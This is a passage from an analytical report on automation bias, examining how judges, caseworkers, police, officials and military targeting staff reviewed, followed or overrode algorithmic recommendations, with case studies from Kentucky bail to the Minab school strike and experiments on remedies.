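About 10% of the judges outperformed the algorithm. Luck alone doesn't explain this, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise). The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others did, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. They had no more experience and were no more likely to have a law degree. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, but this was the only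 significant result among eight characteristics, and eight independent tests have about a one in three chance of producing at least one significant result by chance.

The better judges seem to have differed from the weaker ones in how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. Angelova and her co-authors built a second model to predict each group's decisions from the information available to both the judges and the algorithm. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the other information they used must have helped. What the weaker judges added was mostly noise, since they did worse than their model.

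For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address and too little to the warnings that pretrial officers had added to the report. After a defendant in another of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became much more likely to detain low-risk people. In a survey, they gave more importance than the better judges did to demographic factors such as race, and less to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford to pay.

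The override rate is therefore as poor a measure of scrutiny as the adherence rate. Staff who reject 18% of recommendations may be examining each one carefully or reacting to last week's news. Angelova and her co-authors cite a similar finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that managers who often overrode a hiring test ended up with worse employees.

### A hotline with faulty scores

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, studied staff who could check at least part of their software's work. Bail judges, by contrast, have to predict behaviour, and nobody can look up the right answer. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scored each call from 1 to 20, based on how likely the children were to end up in care or be the subject of another call. Staff decided whether to send somebody to investigate. If the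 predicted risk of care was 18 or higher, the tool labelled the investigation mandatory, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

For more than a year, a fault caused the tool to read some of the county's records as zeros. The calculation could leave out a child's history with the welfare service, for example, and produce the wrong score. No ethics board would have allowed researchers to give workers wrong scores deliberately, but the fault let them compare the scores workers saw with the correct ones, which they calculated later.

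Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated about 30% of those whose displayed score was correct or too high, but nearly 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one displayed. Even when the fault had lowered a high-risk family's score by more than 12 points, workers were as likely to investigate as if the tool had displayed the mandatory label. They seem to have avoided most of the omission errors that the fault could have caused.

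They were worse at catching scores that were too high. Workers investigated 66% of all cases with the mandatory label and 57% of those given that label by mistake, compared with 45% of calls overall. But many of the mislabelled families had true scores just under the threshold, so it's hard to say how many of these investigations were commission errors. Below the top scores, workers treated inflated scores much like correct ones.

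Workers did take the tool into account. The share of calls they investigated stayed at about 45%, but among families whose true score called for a mandatory investigation, it rose from 58% before the tool to 71% after. Investigators also found that more of the families needed help, with 44% of investigations leading to a new case or being connected to an open one, up from 37%.

De-Arteaga and her co-authors can't prove what allowed workers to depart from bad scores, but they suggest several causes. Workers heard the call, which the tool had no access to. They could also look up the correct history in the county's records, even when the tool had processed it as zero, and they had time to do so. This made scores easy to check and errors likely to be caught. Angelova and her co-authors cite a related result by Agarwal and colleagues, in which an algorithm's predictions didn't make radiologists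 more accurate on average unless the radiologists also had contextual information about the patient.

These workers had also learned the job before the tool existed. The researchers ask whether people hired later would do as well, and Bainbridge had the same worry about deskilling in control rooms. They also wonder whether showing an explanation beside the score would have helped. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, but workers might equally have trusted the list and stopped opening the original records.

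The study may make the workers look somewhat better than they were. The recalculated scores sometimes used information that had changed since the call, such as who the suspected abuser was. If an investigation produced that information, some of the original scores look too low in hindsight because a worker had decided to investigate. The researchers think these changes had much less influence than the fault. Outcomes are also missing here for the families that workers screened out, because investigators never visited them.

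### Domestic violence ratings in Spain

The 95% adherence rate commonly cited for VioGén lacks any comparison of this kind. *Instrucción 1/2025* (Ministerio del Interior, 2025), a set of rules from Spain's interior ministry, reports more than 7.1 million assessments since 2007. If officers kept the system's rating in 95% of them, they changed it about 356,000 times. Researchers could learn a lot from those cases, but they would face a harder version of the bail problem, because police protection may prevent the attack that a raised rating predicted.

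Outside researchers have also struggled to get access. *Auditoría Externa del sistema VioGén* (2022) recounts that Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, asked the ministry for information and a meeting in 2018, and got the meeting only after a member of parliament stepped in. Eticas later offered to audit the system from the inside, confidentially and for free, but the audit it published was external.

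Under the 2019 rules, each risk level came with a standard set of police measures and a deadline for the next assessment. A poster by Martinez, Garcia and colleagues gives the deadlines as 60 days for low risk, 30 for medium, 7 for high and 72 hours for extreme. If an officer moved a woman from medium to high, her colleagues therefore had to reassess the case about four times as often. A busy station would have had a reason to accept the lower rating even if both choices took a single click.

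Estévez Mendoza's *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres* discusses a September 2020 ruling in which Spain's national court ordered the ministry to pay compensation for an error in calculating a woman's risk. Liability for such errors gives the ministry a reason to want accurate ratings, but it gives an individual officer much less reason unless the ministry passes on some of the consequences.

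The rules changed on 30 June 2025, about five months after Lina's death, when *Instrucción 1/2025* took effect along with a new version of the software, VioGén 2. The instruction sets compulsory protection measures for each risk level and provides for alerts to judges and prosecutors about cases that could turn more violent or lethal. El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model also abolishes the "negligible" level, which called for the least protection. An adherence rate from 2014 is weak evidence of how officers use this version. The alerts may help courts notice dangerous cases, but they could also lead to omission errors if prosecutors come to assume that a case without an alert is safe.

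### Immigration cases in the United Kingdom

Outsiders know less about Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), a tool the UK Home Office uses in immigration enforcement. It applies "business rules" to include or exclude cases that meet certain conditions, and recommends what an official should consider doing next. The Home Office told the ICO, the UK's information regulator, that the tool gives staff more time for casework because they spend less time searching for the next case.

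Privacy International's *Automating the hostile environment* reports that it took the campaign group a year of freedom of information requests to obtain documents about the tool. Parts of the rules remain secret. In *Home Office* (2024), the ICO decided that the department could withhold them because publication could harm immigration control. In August 2025 the group filed its *ICO complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* (2025), attaching redacted manuals for caseworkers and managers. Computer Weekly reports that the 94-page complaint also covers a tool for reviewing electronic tags, and that the ICO could ban the Home Office from using the algorithms unlawfully.

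Secrecy about the rules makes scrutiny harder for the people affected and their lawyers. For automation bias, the work required to reject a recommendation matters at least as much. If officials must give a written reason only when they reject one, a high adherence rate partly reflects the extra paperwork. The Home Office's description of IPIC explains how the tool arrives at a recommendation but not how much work it takes to reject one.

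The American systems give some idea of how much this effort matters.

| | What it took to reject the recommendation | Share followed |
|---|---|---|
| Kentucky, lenient bail | A reason, often just a few words by phone | About half |
| Mid-Atlantic city, release | Judges were free to override | 88% |
| Mid-Atlantic city, detention | Judges were free to override | 46% |
| Allegheny County, mandatory investigation | A supervisor's approval | 66% |

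Officials don't always follow recommendations more often when rejecting them takes more effort. Hotline staff declined a third of the "mandatory" investigations although they needed permission, while judges followed most recommendations to release although they could freely override them. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, but paperwork clearly isn't the only reason officials follow recommendations. In Kentucky, a few words such as "flight risk" were enough to justify an override, and the recommendation still had a large effect. To isolate the effect of paperwork, an agency could require written reasons for both accepting and rejecting recommendations in some offices, and only for rejecting them in others.

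IPIC also determines which cases officials look at. An official working through its suggestions can reject a bad one, but she won't come across the cases it left out, and no rejection form would reveal those omissions.

### Colonoscopy after exposure to AI

The best-known evidence that people lose skills after working with AI comes from medical records. In the Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues, the share of colonoscopies without AI in which doctors found an adenoma fell by about a fifth after clinics introduced the software.

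The study compares the same centres before and after they received the software. It has no comparison group like Kentucky's high-risk defendants to show what would have happened anyway. Comparing these centres with similar ones that hadn't yet received the software would account for changes that affected all of them, such as the season.

It wouldn't account for changes in which patients had colonoscopies without AI. If doctors at a centre with the software tended to use it for patients who seemed more likely to have growths, the remaining patients would have fewer growths. Randomly assigning patients to colonoscopies with or without AI would solve this, provided that the researchers also measured how the same doctors performed before they first used the software.

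Nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed, either, because the clinical records include only the ones they found, just as court records can't show what a detained defendant would have done if released. The detection rate therefore depends on how many patients had adenomas as well as on how carefully doctors looked. Examining some patients again soon after the first examination would separate the two effects, but it would mean extra expense and discomfort for those patients.

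Even a real drop could mean that the doctors were looking less carefully rather than that they had lost a skill. Researchers could test this by asking the doctors to find growths in recorded examinations without help. If the doctors did as well as before, they would have kept the skill but stopped using it.

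## Inquiries and incident reports from welfare, air defence and targeting

Official inquiries usually start with a decision or policy that has already gone badly wrong, whereas bail and hotline records cover thousands of ordinary decisions. Investigators can question the people involved, read their instructions and reconstruct what was on their screens, which nobody does for each of 131,000 bail cases. They can therefore trace a possible chain of failure from a bad input, through a human reviewer, to the person harmed.

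Inquiries and incident reports can't show how often reviewers miss a system's errors. Suppose reviewers catch 99 of every 100 serious errors, and each one they miss leads to an inquiry. Anyone who read only the inquiries would see reviewers fail every time. Investigators also know the outcome, so evidence against the system's recommendation can look more obvious to them than it did to the person on duty.

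An inquiry also rarely establishes that people would have done better without the system. People chose the target without an AI recommendation when an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, killing three people. George Tenet, then CIA director, told Congress that his staff had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency but had located the wrong building, and that their databases still had the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target but didn't manage to stop the strike.

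### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

Dutch parents receive childcare allowance in advance, based on estimates of their income and hours of care, and the tax authority's benefits office settles the amount later. In 2020, the Dutch Data Protection Authority investigated the office's use of nationality, and a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, examined the wider scandal over its treatment of parents.

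The office used a risk model trained on earlier correct and incorrect applications. The model scored new applications, and an official manually checked those with the highest scores. For a time, one of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. The Data Protection Authority found this unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) adds that the official received no information about why an application had a high score. She could still test the application by asking for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, but the unexplained score gave her no idea where to look. The score may also have made ordinary gaps in the paperwork seem suspicious, as anchoring would predict.

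Even a reviewer who judged every application correctly couldn't have corrected the choice of whom to check. Suppose, with invented numbers, that equal numbers of Dutch and non-Dutch parents apply, and 10% of the applications in each group contain a mistake. If the office checks 100 Dutch parents and 300 non-Dutch parents, it finds 10 mistakes among the Dutch parents and 30 among the others. Every finding is right, but non-Dutch parents are three times as likely to face a demand for money. If the office then trains its model on those mistakes without allowing for how many people it checked in each group, the model will wrongly predict that non-Dutch parents make more mistakes.

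Officials also had limited power over what happened next. The benefits office treated entitlement as all or nothing. For example, if a parent received €10,000 and could prove that she had paid only €1,800 of her own €2,000 share of the costs, the office could reclaim the whole €10,000. The highest administrative court accepted this reading of the law until October 2019. So even an official who was sure a parent had made an innocent mistake could conclude that the rules required full repayment.

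Parents had trouble contesting these decisions because the office often didn't tell them which document was missing. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, warned that the office had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but her managers did not follow her advice.

That group of cases limits what the scandal can show about automation bias. A team of fraud investigators suspected a childminding agency and stopped payments to about 300 families who used it, without first establishing that each family had done anything wrong. A government advisory committee led by Piet Hein Donner called this "institutional bias". The suspicion came from people, so the harm to these families isn't evidence that officials deferred to the risk model, even though the model and the fraud team were part of the same harsh system.

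The official findings show that staff were not in a good position to check the scores and could do little to soften the consequences. These conditions make over-reliance plausible but do not measure it. To show automation bias, investigators would need to know how officials treated similar applications with high and low scores, and how often they cleared the ones the model had flagged.

### Debts without a reviewer in Australia

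By contrast, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, largely removed the reviewer. It compared the income people had reported to the benefits agency with their annual income in tax records. Where it lacked details of when they had earned the money, it spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. She correctly reports no income while unemployed. The scheme averages her $13,000 over the whole year, which gives $500 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden $6,500 while on benefits. She gets a debt unless she can find her old payslips.

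Before the scheme, staff investigated about 20,000 of these mismatches a year. At its height, the scheme started about 20,000 investigations a week. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

The government moved the work of checking (c in the checking model) from its staff to the people it accused, many of whom no longer had the records. Automation bias among caseworkers can't explain debts that no caseworker examined. It is also a poor explanation for the decision to launch the scheme, because government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. Some staff noticed the problem too. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised it with senior managers in 2017, but the scheme continued for more than two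 years. Training staff to question the software would have done little, because those who did question it lacked the authority to stop the scheme.

### Patriot and Vincennes

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken both aircraft for missiles. In *Algorithms of war*, published by Wavell Room, Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) present these deaths as a result of operators trusting the system too much. They quote a later investigation's finding that "operators were trained to trust the system's software."

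The British inquiry into the Tornado found a longer list of causes. The crew had about a minute to decide. The aircraft's identification signal probably wasn't working, and the battery lacked communications equipment that could have shown it more of the air traffic. The system's criteria for recognising a missile were too broad. The crew had so little evidence that the system was wrong that it's hard to say how much of their trust was excessive at that moment. The main decisions about trust came earlier, when the army trained the crews and chose the settings.

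The second shooting is a less clear case of automation bias. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre recounts that an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready while the battery was still in automatic mode, so the missiles launched without an order to fire. If so, the crew misunderstood what the system would do next, rather than approving a wrong recommendation to shoot.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units. Even a tiny error rate could therefore produce false alarms. At an invented rate of one error per 100,000 observations, a system that observed friendly aircraft a million times would mistake them for missiles 10 times. Patriot units also engaged nine real Iraqi missiles, so only 9 of the 19 alarms, or 47%, would be correct. A crew could thus know that its system almost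 never misreads a friendly aircraft and still trust a missile warning far too much. The same trust would be sensible in a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft nearby.

On 3 July 1988, the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use this as an example of algorithm aversion, roughly the opposite of automation bias, because the ship's Aegis combat system "correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner" and the crew rejected its output.

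According to the US Navy's investigation, Aegis recorded accurate data showing the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but it did not identify the plane as an airliner. Crew members, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, reported a fighter descending towards them. The investigators suggested that stress had led the crew to fit the data to the attack they expected.

This looks more like confirmation bias than distrust of a computer. The crew may not have known that they were contradicting the system. The large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a small display. Some later analysts also think that the system had reassigned the airliner's original track number to another plane, which was descending. If so, an officer who entered the old number would have seen the other plane's correct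 altitude.

Telling crews to trust their systems less might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have helped Flight 655, because that crew needed to believe the data.

### Lavender in Gaza

The most prominent example of possible over-reliance in targeting is the Israeli army's use of a system called Lavender. In April 2024, the Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said Lavender estimated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to an armed group and, early in the war, marked up to 37,000 as suspected militants. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises the outlet's findings as a human "rubber stamp" on a system that was wrong up to 10% of the time.

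If this account is right, the check had almost no chance of catching most errors. Confirming that a target was male would reveal that the system had picked out a woman, but not that it had mistaken a male police officer or relief worker for a fighter. In the checking model, d would be close to zero for those men, however careful the reviewer was.

The Israeli military said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the requirements of international law and Israeli directives.

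Kahn and colleagues also doubt the original account's claim that operators had only seconds to decide on strikes the system proposed. They call it "likely incorrect", citing a December 2024 report by Elizabeth Dwoskin of the *Washington Post*. They think the way the army used Lavender reflected how much certainty its commanders required, which is a matter of Israel's rules of engagement. Keating repeated the earlier description of a rubber stamp in October 2026 without mentioning this challenge.

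The two accounts disagree about how long officers spent reviewing targets, but they partly agree about who set the standard. If commanders knew that one in ten people on the list did not belong there and told their officers to approve targets anyway, an officer who did so quickly would be following a policy. Calling that automation bias would blame the wrong person. The policy could still lead to many unlawful deaths. The term would fit if commanders required a full independent check and officers skipped it because Lavender was usually right.

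Outsiders can't settle this without the army's records, such as how long officers spent on each target, what other intelligence they had and how many proposed targets they rejected. An officer's recollection of spending 20 seconds on a target is serious evidence that some approvals were cursory, but accounts from six officers are too few to establish how common this was across an army. Nor can we tell from an army's description of its rules whether people followed them.

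### Maven and the school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published in the Los Angeles Times, gives the fullest account of how this happened. It relies heavily on anonymous officials who worked on the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

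The strongest evidence is physical. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. Commercial satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls and a football pitch. The American targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

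Most of what is known about the software comes from the anonymous officials. Palantir's Maven Smart System combines more than 150 kinds of data to help commanders plan operations and choose targets. The officials told Bloomberg that the site was entered into Maven with its wrong label, alongside other potential targets, and later became a recommended target for the first day. Some staff at Central Command, which ran the operation, relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir's spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that nothing showed its software was at fault.

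If the officials are right, this may have been an omission error. Staff took the lack of a warning to mean there was no problem, although Maven may not have been checking for problems. As in the earlier example of a caseworker and a supervisor who each expect the other to check, some staff seem to have left the checking to the software, while its maker considered the data the government's responsibility.

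Several things that would show how far the software mattered remain unknown:

- **Whether AI chose the school.** Somebody entered the site as a potential target, and it came out as a recommended one. The public accounts don't establish whether an AI model ranked it highly or a planner selected it in Maven. As The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out, nothing in the reporting shows that an AI system independently decided to attack a school.
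- **Whether planners working by hand would have caught the mistake.** They would have started from the same database. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to it.
- **What the people who approved the strike saw.** The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* cites a *New York Times* finding that they used satellite images about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is puzzling, because images that old would date from around 2019, after the pitch and painted walls had appeared. They may have been older than reported or too unclear to show these features, or the staff may have failed to recognise them.

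The lack of reviewers could also explain much of what went wrong. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by about 90%, and Central Command's went from ten people to one. None of the remaining staff reviewed the site. Such reviews had become routine but weren't compulsory, and it is unclear whether one would have exposed the mistake. The US struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If each review took 30 minutes (an invented figure), 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, which is just over four days for ten people working 12 hours a day and about six weeks for one.

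Since the strike, Palantir has added a feature that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it has already caught some. The feature should make the staff's expectations of Maven more realistic, but it can only compare information it can reach. If the analyst's 2019 note is still in a separate system, Maven will not find a contradiction. Staff who know the software checks for outdated intelligence may also check less themselves.

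The Pentagon's report could answer some of these questions. Officials said months ago that it was almost complete, but according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, advisers to Hegseth want to withhold it until after the November 2026 elections at the earliest. Both houses of Congress are considering provisions that would force its release.

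### A false report about a Chinese ship

On 18 September 2026, CNN reported that American forces had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of an intelligence report produced with AI. According to Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot during the war with Iran. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the standard intelligence report format, and circulated the report.

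Military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely and discovered the error. Four sources told CNN about the preparations, and one said the episode "almost started a war". The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions.

Keating calls this an apparent textbook example of automation bias. The analyst may well have accepted the chatbot's answer too readily, but CNN couldn't establish what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government system. It also isn't clear what the manifest contained. If it plainly listed something harmless, the analyst ignored contrary evidence. If the entry was ambiguous and the analyst had no better source, circulating a guess as a finding was still reckless, but it's harder to say what evidence the analyst missed.

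The officials who acted on the report apparently didn't know at first that a chatbot had helped to write it, so they can't have deferred to it because it came from a computer. They trusted a familiar kind of document that is normally an analyst's work, and each of them could reasonably assume that somebody had already checked it. A warning about automation bias wouldn't have helped them until they learned that AI was involved.

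Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there had always been bad intelligence officers who did not ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it easier for them to be confident and harder to see the sources. Her account suggests that the episode was not an entirely new kind of failure. It was also a partial success, because closer scrutiny stopped the operation. Journalists probably never hear about incidents in which a reviewer steps in earlier.

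No official account has confirmed or corrected CNN's report, and in early October Keating said it was still not known how the error came to light. The gap in rules may extend beyond this incident. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that officials familiar with the government's AI systems described no single standard for checking the systems' output.

### Do commanders still decide?

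All three recent cases had a human between the software and the use of force. Militaries often say this makes decision-support systems less worrying than autonomous weapons. Dorsey and Bo (2025) dispute that view in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, using the reported Israeli systems as their main example.

They argue that software shapes a commander's decision before anyone approves a strike, by helping to identify, select and nominate targets. She can reject a target on the list but may never see the alternatives, or the doubts that an analyst would have developed while assembling the case by hand. If the software also works much faster than people, she receives more targets and gives each one less attention, so cognitive biases and system errors can more easily distort her oversight. She still formally makes the decision, but her involvement may no longer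 be meaningful.

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI helps his staff process large amounts of information and that humans make the final decision on what to strike and when. His statement addresses the charge that a machine decided to attack, but not Dorsey and Bo's argument, because an officer with full authority can still approve every recommendation. Similarly, a Spanish police officer can be free to change a VioGén rating and never do so.

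Faster processing can improve the human decision. Kahn and colleagues report that, using Maven, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) argues that software can take over technical details and leave people more time for larger questions, including whether an attack complies with international humanitarian law. More human control also isn't always safer. The US Navy instructs F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch, because the flight computer handles the launch better and a pilot's corrections make a crash more likely.

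The catapult example is a good argument against assuming that a human always helps, but it applies poorly to targeting. A launch takes seconds and follows known physics, and everybody can see whether it worked. Whether a building is still a barracks depends on what people have done there since the last photograph, and an attacker who misjudged it may never learn of the mistake. Kahn warns that simply putting a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security, but doesn't claim that commanders should stay out of targeting.

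The stronger point, about time, depends on how an army uses the time it saves. Suppose ten analysts each work eight hours a day, for a total of 80 hours, and each target takes three hours to prepare by hand and one hour to check.

| | Targets a day | Preparation per target | Checking per target |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 20 | 3 hours | 1 hour |
| With software, same number of targets | 20 | 5 minutes | 3 hours 55 minutes |
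| With software, as many targets as possible | 480 | 5 minutes | 5 minutes |

The same software nearly quadruples the checking of each target in the second row, as in Kahn's argument, and almost eliminates it in the third, as in Dorsey and Bo's. These numbers are invented, but the reports from Iran are closer to the third row. Officials told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes, and that the demand for an overwhelming attack shortened the time for finalising targets. Political and military leaders chose this pace, which the software made possible.

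The Wavell Room article also doubts that a final check can restore all of the lost understanding, even if an army leaves time for one. Officers come to understand a situation partly by making the plan, so someone who receives a finished plan misses some of that understanding. Some evidence also takes time to appear. To learn who uses a building, observers have to watch people come and go, and no computer can speed this up. After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, the commander responsible said his forces had not had "the luxury of time" to establish these patterns. That strike was also a human failure, so it is a stronger argument for slowing down than for doing without AI.

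Kahn and colleagues accept that people may misuse these systems, but attribute the problem mainly to human error, unless an army's procedures tell operators to implement recommendations without thinking. This leaves out a case in between, where an army could tell its officers to examine every target carefully but give them only five minutes for each. The checks can then become superficial without any officer being careless. The West Point cadets, who followed only about one in twelve wrong recommendations, never faced a long queue of cases, so their results don't show how they would cope with one.

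Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses at a September congressional hearing raised similar concerns, questioning whether human approval is enough to ensure control. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, goes further, arguing that Western militaries can't keep their present form of oversight while targeting at machine speed. He wants them to redesign oversight rather than abandon it, by agreeing in advance which judgements must stay human and using AI to improve review as well as speed up strikes. He draws on British practice, in which a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. Software that produces more lawful options doesn't shorten the policy discussion that each option needs.

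## What restores scrutiny: tested remedies and legal duties

Like Summers, most people who worry about automation bias want better human review rather than none. Researchers have tested several ways to improve review and found it easier to make people check more than decide better. In terms of the checking model, some remedies make the consequences of missing an error worse for the reviewer, and some correct her beliefs about the system's error rate. Others make checking easier or stop her from settling on the system's answer too soon.

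A remedy can do harm if it makes reviewers reject good advice. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, and training leads its users to reject 6 more of the 20 wrong recommendations. If it also leads them to reject another 1% of the 980 right ones, they lose about 10 good recommendations to get rid of 6 bad ones. That could still be worthwhile if following a wrong recommendation does much more damage than rejecting a right one. An agency would need to know both effects to tell, but many experiments report only the increase in wrong recommendations rejected.

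### Holding reviewers to account

*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that students in a flight simulation showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* describes a similar result with 52 undergraduates on a simulated combat identification task. The aid was right 60% of the time for some students and 80% for others. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those held accountable for their performance.

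In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes on which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, and *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports the same pattern for students. But the researchers found this only when they looked back through the data. Careful pilots may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case the feeling doesn't cause the checking. Perhaps a researcher's request for justification also added little because flying is the pilots' job and they already felt responsible enough.

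What officials have to account for also matters. The official who feared blame in the earlier example overrode only when she was more than 80% sure that the system was wrong, because she stood to lose four times as much by overriding a good recommendation as by following a bad one. If her manager reviews overrides but not approvals, overriding becomes riskier for her and she does it even less. If the manager reviews a random sample of all her decisions and both losses double, she has more reason to check, but she still needs to be 80% sure before she overrides. That threshold changes only if the ratio between the two losses changes. An agency could lower it by protecting staff who override for a documented reason and turn out to be wrong.

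In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources together with an AI agent. The half who expected to justify their strategy took longer and shared more resources with the AI. Sharing more may have been right in a cooperative task, but it suggests that accountability makes people more conscientious in general rather than specifically more sceptical of software.

### Warnings and training

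Two easy remedies are telling people that the system makes mistakes and telling them that they are responsible for the decision. *Check the box!* (Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues, 2023) compared the two. Its 93 participants, mostly psychology students, played recruiters. For each of two jobs, they had up to ten minutes to choose five of ten applicants, using a dashboard that rated each applicant's suitability. Five applicants were better suited than the rest. The dashboard overrated two applicants who didn't meet an essential requirement, and underrated one because it didn't recognise an academic title.

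Everyone received basic instructions. One group also read that similar systems had made errors and that participants should check all the relevant information. Another read that European data protection law obliged participants to verify the dashboard's assessment, that participants were responsible for the decision, and that they would have to explain it afterwards. Half of each group saw a single percentage score for each applicant, and the other half saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality.

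| | Basic instructions | Error warning | Responsibility notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed pages opened, first job | 8.3 | 15.2 | 10.5 |
| Detailed pages opened, second job | 8.4 | 14.8 | 9.9 |
| Seconds on pages beyond the overview, first job | 310 | 231 | 286 |
| Seconds on pages beyond the overview, second job | 344 | 337 | 334 |
| Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5, first job | 4.10 | 4.39 | 4.16 |
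| Suitable applicants chosen, out of 5, second job | 4.46 | 4.39 | 4.19 |

(The times are sums of the published averages for each kind of page.)

Kupfer and colleagues conclude that warning people about errors is important. Their warning led participants to open more pages, but it didn't significantly improve their choices, and participants don't seem to have spent more time looking beyond the overview. For the second job, checking increased significantly only on the pages with transcripts of applicants' conversations with a chatbot, where participants couldn't have seen any of the dashboard's errors. The warned group still rated their own decisions significantly higher than the group with basic instructions rated theirs. An agency that judged the warning by clicks or staff confidence would therefore wrongly conclude that it had worked.

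All the groups did well, which left little room for improvement, and groups of about 30 people are too small to reveal a modest benefit. People who opened more of the detailed pages did choose better applicants (correlations of 0.49 and 0.34), but this may only be because diligent people do both.

The responsibility notice did not significantly affect checking or choices. The study is too small to rule out a useful effect, but the result is discouraging because the notice is close to what many agencies would naturally write. Showing separate ratings instead of one score made people look at the overview longer but did not change how much they checked elsewhere or whom they chose.

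More specific training worked better in Skitka's experiment comparing students working alone and in pairs. She told some students that they could verify the aid's instructions, and others that they must. A third group also had to verify, but was also taught that people tend to rely on such aids too much, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Out of six wrong instructions, the groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 respectively. The third group made about a third fewer commission errors than the first, while the order to verify alone had no significant effect. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen made no difference either.

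Even the trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and they missed about as many unannounced events as everyone else. That asymmetry makes sense because a student who has learned about commission errors can remember the lesson whenever an instruction appears, but nothing on the screen reminds her about omission errors. The published results don't show whether trained students also ignored more correct instructions.

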